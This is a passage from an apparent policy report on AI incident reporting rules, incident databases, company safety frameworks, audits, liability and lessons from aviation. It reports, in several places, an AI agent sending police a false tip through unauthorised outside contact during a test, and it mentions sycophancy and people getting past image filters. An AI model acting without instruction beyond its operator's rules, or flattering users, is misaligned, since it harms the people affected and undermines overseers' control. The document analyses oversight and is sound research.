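| Event | California and New York | EU rules for models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| A lawyer files a brief with invented cases | No | Probably not |
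| A summary omits an allergy and the patient dies | Probably not, since nobody lost control of the model | Yes, if the model's error contributed |
| A user dies by suicide after months of harmful replies | Probably not | Possibly, but the cause may be in dispute |
| An image editor makes a sexual fake of a real woman | No | Possibly, as a breach of rights |
| A model sends the police a false tip | No | Probably not |

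Most hallucinations and many abusive images therefore fall outside the new reporting duties, although older laws cover some of them. US law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they become aware of, and EU data-protection law gives organisations 72 hours to report most leaks of personal data.

Narrow definitions keep the number of reports manageable. If a service gave out 10,000 dangerous doses a day, as in the earlier example, individual reports would overwhelm the office receiving them. But officials should know about a fault on that scale. They would learn more from a quarterly error rate, measured on a sample of ordinary use, than from thousands of reports or none.

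The agencies' voluntary practices define incidents more broadly, in a way that would probably include the police tip. The definition covers significant actions that an agent takes without instruction and that break the operator's explicit or implicit rules, including unauthorised contact with outsiders during a test. The practices also define near-misses as events that could easily have become incidents.

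All the legal deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident or establishes that one has occurred. Anthropic told the police nine days after finding the tip, which is faster than California's 15 days but slower than New York's 72 hours. A one-hour deadline would have removed only those nine days from the 81. To shorten the rest, a law would have to require monitoring, such as by setting how soon a developer must review the logs of any test that can reach the public internet.

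A formal report is also a slow way to warn other companies. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), another set of slides from the May workshop, distinguishes formally notifying an authority from the continuing exchange of safety information among developers, researchers and governments. A warning about forms could have helped another developer testing its agents on live websites in August, whether or not the warning met any legal definition.

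### What a count of incidents can show

Several public databases collect incidents, including the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor and MIT's AI Incident Tracker. They help at the start of a risk assessment. For example, a hospital planning a summary tool can look up what went wrong elsewhere. Even a single well-documented case proves that a type of failure can happen outside a laboratory.

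Rao and colleagues report that each database has its own criteria and that coverage depends heavily on the news. Even the basic categories are hard to apply. Sean McGregor, who presented the AI Incident Database at the workshop, separates accidents, attacks on AI systems and deliberate misuse, but notes that misuse becomes a security incident if a hosted model was supposed to refuse the request. A fake sexual image would then count as a security incident if someone made it by getting past a website's filter, but only as misuse if someone made it with a downloaded model that had no filter.

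A rising count does not show that AI is becoming more dangerous. The number of entries in a year is roughly

$$R = U \times h \times s,$$

where $U$ is the number of times people use AI, $h$ is the share of uses that cause harm, and $s$ is the share of harmful events that reach the database. The figures below are invented.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1 billion | 3 billion |
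| Harmful uses per million | 1 | 0.5 |
| Harmful events | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Share that reach the database | 1% | 2% |
| Database entries | 10 | 30 |

The number of entries triples, although each use has become half as risky and total harm has risen by only half. A broader definition of an incident or a surge in press interest would also raise $s$, and the count could fall just because journalists lost interest. The database of false citations in court filings has the same limitation.

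The incidents recorded also differ enormously in scale. A database could record millions of sexualised images from Grok as one incident and a single false police tip as another. Some harm never becomes an entry because it is visible only when many people's results are compared. For example, a woman cannot tell from her own result that her salary estimate is 2% too low because of her sex.

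## Whether formal risk management reduces harm

Researchers have reasonable evidence about whether organisations adopt risk-management frameworks, weaker evidence about whether they follow them, and almost none about whether following them reduces harm. Even an organisation that follows a framework faithfully may harm as many people as before.

### Who has adopted a framework

More organisations are writing policies for responsible AI use, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review of the field, finds that this work is not keeping pace with the spread of AI.

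Around the time of a 2024 summit in Seoul, many of the companies that build the most capable models promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that twelve companies had published frameworks and six had promised to but had not. One of the six, the Chinese developer now called Z.ai, still had not published one in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

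Stelling and colleagues, who work for the nonprofit SaferAI, also graded the commitments in the twelve documents. They used 65 weighted criteria, such as whether a company states the maximum risk it will accept. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, and seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. A framework combining the best published provision on each criterion would score 54%, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying their competitors.

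The standard is demanding because its criteria come from industries such as nuclear power. SaferAI's staff had adapted those criteria to AI, and SaferAI had also helped the Emirati company G42 write the framework that came third. More importantly, the grades cover only documents, so a company could earn good marks for a danger threshold that is far too high to catch a dangerous model.

### Whether companies keep their promises

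In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 companies to make eight voluntary commitments, on subjects including red teaming, watermarks and the protection of model weights from theft. Apple joined them in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched for evidence that the companies had published by the end of 2024. On average, companies satisfied 53% of the questions. OpenAI satisfied 83% and Apple 13%. The average for protecting weights was only 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. (The paper elsewhere gives 22.9%, which is impossible if eleven companies scored zero and nobody got full marks.)

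A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because it may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. A point is also weak evidence that a company kept its promise. The average for watermarks was 92%, partly because companies that make no images or sound passed automatically. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

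The study also cannot show that the commitments changed how the companies behaved. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories already had practices that fitted the commitments.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured openness instead, scoring 13 companies on whether they disclosed 100 kinds of information, such as the sources of their training data. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, but Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* points out that the index had changed its questions for the first time. The group of companies had also changed, so the 18-point fall could overstate or understate the real decline by an unknown amount. Some companies did become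 more secretive. In 2024, for instance, AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

Companies disclosed especially little about how people use their models after release and what effects that use has. Researchers would need this information to find out whether risk management reduces harm.

For the broader AI Safety Index of July 2026, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents, test results and a survey of the companies. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. On the indicators for current harms, Anthropic got a B− and xAI an F. These grades are still expert judgements about companies, and the index does not count the people injured by their products. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns customers that the scores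 do not certify how safely a model performs in use.

| Assessment | What earns a good score | How a company could score well without reducing harm |
|---|---|---|
| Stelling and colleagues | Firm, detailed commitments in a framework | Write a strict policy and break it |
| Wang and colleagues | Public evidence of a promised action | Offer rewards for reporting faults, then leave the faults alone |
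| Wan and colleagues | Disclosure of information | Publish a high error rate and accept it |
| Future of Life Institute | Experts' approval of tests, policies and conduct | Do well on tests that miss the faults users meet |

A company can also rewrite a pledge to avoid breaking it. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached certain danger limits. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios interprets the findings as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have built a durable alternative.

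xAI provides a specific example. Its draft framework set numerical limits on dangerous capabilities. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's limits in tests of hacking ability, and the final framework, published in August, left those limits out. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI had also promised to share test results but released Grok 4 without a model card.

Anthropic received the highest overall grade in the index even though it had weakened its pledge by then.

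### No study of outcomes

No published study compares harm in similar organisations with and without a formal framework for AI risk. Irigoyen and colleagues find that many methods of assessing AI risk are still theoretical or limited to one field, and have not been thoroughly tested across different organisations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is too early to judge how new legal requirements will affect companies' practices or the amount of harm.

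In the nearest attempt, *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) used software to search reports of 480 incidents in the AI Incident Database for keywords about monitoring, notification and other measures. They classed 77.1% of the incidents as showing no evidence of the monitoring that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Organisations had found only 24 of the incidents through their own monitoring. Of these, 87.5% counted as fully or partly compliant with the monitoring rule, compared with 5.3% of the incidents that outsiders discovered.

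The method largely guarantees such a large gap. The software treated how an incident came to light as one sign of monitoring, so an organisation that found its own fault was already close to being classed as having monitoring. News reports also seldom describe a company's internal procedures, and the EU duties did not yet apply to these systems. Above all, a database of failures leaves out every organisation whose monitoring prevented one. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that the better-monitored organisations may simply be better run.

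A convincing study would follow organisations over time. Suppose a group of hospitals adopts a formal process for its summary tools, and allergy errors fall from 10 to 4 in every 10,000 summaries. At similar hospitals without the process, errors fall from 10 to 6 over the same period because the suppliers' models have improved. The estimated effect of the process is

$$(10-4)-(10-6)=2$$

errors per 10,000, a third of the apparent improvement. Researchers would have to check the same number of summaries in both groups, since a hospital that looks harder finds more errors. They would also do well to choose by lot which hospitals start first, because the most careful hospitals are likely to volunteer.

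The evidence for individual treatments is much better. Kalai and colleagues' consistency check, for example, cut GPT-5's wrong answers by about two thirds. Frameworks plausibly reduce harm by making organisations look for such treatments, apply them and check the results. But each step can fail, so a treatment's success in a test is weak evidence that the framework around it works.

### The same model in different hands

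All four company assessments focus on developers. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that this focus is often misplaced. A model asked to write a persuasive email to a company's staff lacks the information to determine whether the request comes from the personnel department or a thief. The text may be identical in both cases, and the danger comes from the link the thief adds. They therefore want most defences against misuse placed outside the model, for example in the software that scans incoming email.

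The same reasoning applies to accidents, since a false summary does more damage in a contract than in a film review. Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, propose that organisations separately record the risks from the use, setting, training data, model and prompts. An organisation that uses an existing model for a new purpose could then keep its findings about the model and assess only what has changed.

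This view would move much of the work from the developer to the deployer. The hospital would test its summary tool on its own records, with its own doctors, whatever the developer's grade. Regulators would inspect hospitals as well as AI companies. Developers would still have to tell deployers what they know about the model, because a hospital cannot examine the training data of a hosted service.

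The argument is weakest where the output is harmful in any setting, as when an image generator produces sexual pictures of children. If the abuser is the person who downloaded the model, there is no responsible deployer to add a safeguard. A developer can also correct a hosted model once for all its customers, which takes far less effort than having each of them work around the same fault.

### Objections to formal risk management

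Critics doubt that anyone can estimate the risks of generative AI. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing may occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which describe what a model can do but not how likely it is to hurt anyone. Better estimates are hard to make, and a precise-looking score can hide the difficulties. Ziosi and colleagues list several: rare disasters have little or no history, many safeguards are too new to have a track record, and researchers have no settled way to combine test results, usage data and incident reports.

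The objection is strong for an AI-assisted biological attack but weak for allergy errors, because a hospital can count them. Even for the attack, a company that releases the model without putting a number on the risk has still treated that risk as acceptable. It can instead state a range, add a safety margin and prefer options with tolerable outcomes across the whole range, such as a limited release that it can reverse.

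Nobody has measured how much engineering time risk management documents take, though engineers often complain that paperwork takes time from repairs. Some documents achieve little, such as X's annual risk reports, which never assessed Grok. Some of the most useful are very short. A single written limit on sycophancy could have delayed OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025. Managers can check when each document last changed a decision and stop producing those that never have.

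Letting companies choose their own risk tolerance is harder to defend. Many developers judge a new model against their previous one or against competitors' models, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can then rise unnoticed. If each release may be 10% riskier than the last, ten releases can multiply the risk by $1.1^{10}$, or about 2.6, while all complying with the rule. Defenders can reply that publishing a limit at least lets outsiders see when it changes. The Future of Life Institute could document the weaker pledges only because companies had put the original ones in writing. Publishing limits helps if somebody has the power to object, as the aviation regulator does when it sets the acceptable rate of catastrophic failure for the whole industry.

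Compliance costs can also favour large companies. A $200,000 assessment takes 2% of annual revenue for a company with $10 million, and 0.002% for one with $10 billion. California and New York address this by limiting their laws to the largest developers. Reusing assessments, as Piorkowski and colleagues suggest, would help small deployers. Small companies can still be among the most transparent. Writer and AI21 Labs, both small, were in the transparency index's top group with IBM. That group averaged 78, while the group containing Google, Meta and OpenAI averaged 36. But disclosure costs less than extensive testing, so these scores do not show that small companies could afford everything a regulator might require.

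The most serious objection is that formal risk management may fail to protect people's rights. Some established methods accept a greater risk in one place if an equal or larger reduction elsewhere offsets it. Such a method could excuse a hiring tool's discrimination against one group on the grounds that the tool made fewer mistakes about everyone else. Ziosi and colleagues agree that discrimination and violations of privacy are hard to express as probabilities and severities, and they leave open whether one unacceptable risk should rule out an entire system. The best answer is to settle prohibitions first, as the EU did with nudification tools, but this means accepting that risk management cannot decide which rights people have.

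### Audits, fines, lawsuits and insurance

An independent auditor with access to internal records could establish whether a company follows its voluntary framework, which Stelling, Wang and their colleagues could not do from public documents. Illinois will be the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

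The reliability of an audit depends heavily on who hires the auditor. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early AI audits in which the developer chose and paid the auditor, defined the scope and might be able to veto publication of bad results. Proposed remedies include assigning auditors in rotation from a regulator's list, paying them from a common fund and giving them a legal right to publish. Auditors also need access to more than a model's output, because testers who see only the output tend to miss problems. Even a thorough compliance audit would not show that the framework prevents harm.

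California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own published framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. This gives cautious lawyers a reason to replace firm commitments, such as a promise to stop at a measured limit, with statements that are hard to violate, such as that the company "may consider" pausing. Legislators could avoid this by specifying the minimum that a framework must contain.

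Lawsuits concern the harm itself, whatever procedures the company followed. In 2025 Anthropic settled *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case brought by authors over pirated books, for $1.5 billion, a large sum for any company. Air Canada paid C$812.02 because its chatbot misstated its refund policy. Liability works best when people know they have been harmed, can prove the cause and can combine their claims. The authors could do all three, but a woman whose salary estimate is 2% too low probably never finds out. Fear of lawsuits may also discourage a company from recording faults, since its records could help the other side. But if a company is accused of negligence, it helps to show that it tested for the fault and acted on the results.

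Insurers could reward careful companies with lower premiums and refuse to cover those without basic safeguards. They can also refuse to cover AI risks at all. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several insurers, including WR Berkley and Great American, had sought permission from US regulators to exclude liabilities linked to AI. An exclusion leaves the company to pay for the harm, which may make it more careful. But the insurer then has no reason to inspect the company's safeguards, and victims may get nothing if the company cannot pay.

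### What aviation can and cannot show

Aviation has a much longer record of learning from reported mistakes. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system through which US pilots, air traffic controllers and others report errors and near-misses. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates US aviation, generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation, and NASA removes their names from the reports. NASA does not regulate airlines, so people have less to fear from reporting honestly.

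In the late 1990s, government and industry also formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which studies accident and incident data and agrees on remedies. The Federal Aviation Administration credits the team with helping to reduce the risk of death on US commercial flights by 83% between 1998 and 2008. No AI framework yet has comparable evidence of reduced harm. The aviation evidence is still weaker than a controlled experiment would provide, because aircraft, warning systems and training were improving at the same time, and there was no similar group of airlines outside the programme for comparison.

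AI lacks several conditions that helped aviation. Airlines know how many hours they fly, so analysts can calculate accident rates, and crashes are hard to overlook. A regulator approves each type of aircraft before it carries passengers and can ground the whole fleet. Aircraft designs stay in service for decades, while a hosted model may change within weeks. People in aviation learned gradually from accidents, and Stelling and colleagues argue that learning this way would be dangerous for AI risks that could be global or irreversible.

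The hospital's summary tool meets more of these conditions than most generative AI. The hospital can count its summaries, check a sample against the records and switch the tool off, and it could share reports of near-misses with other hospitals that use the same model. Stable Diffusion meets hardly any of the conditions, because nobody knows how many images people make with it, and no regulator can recall the copies of the model.
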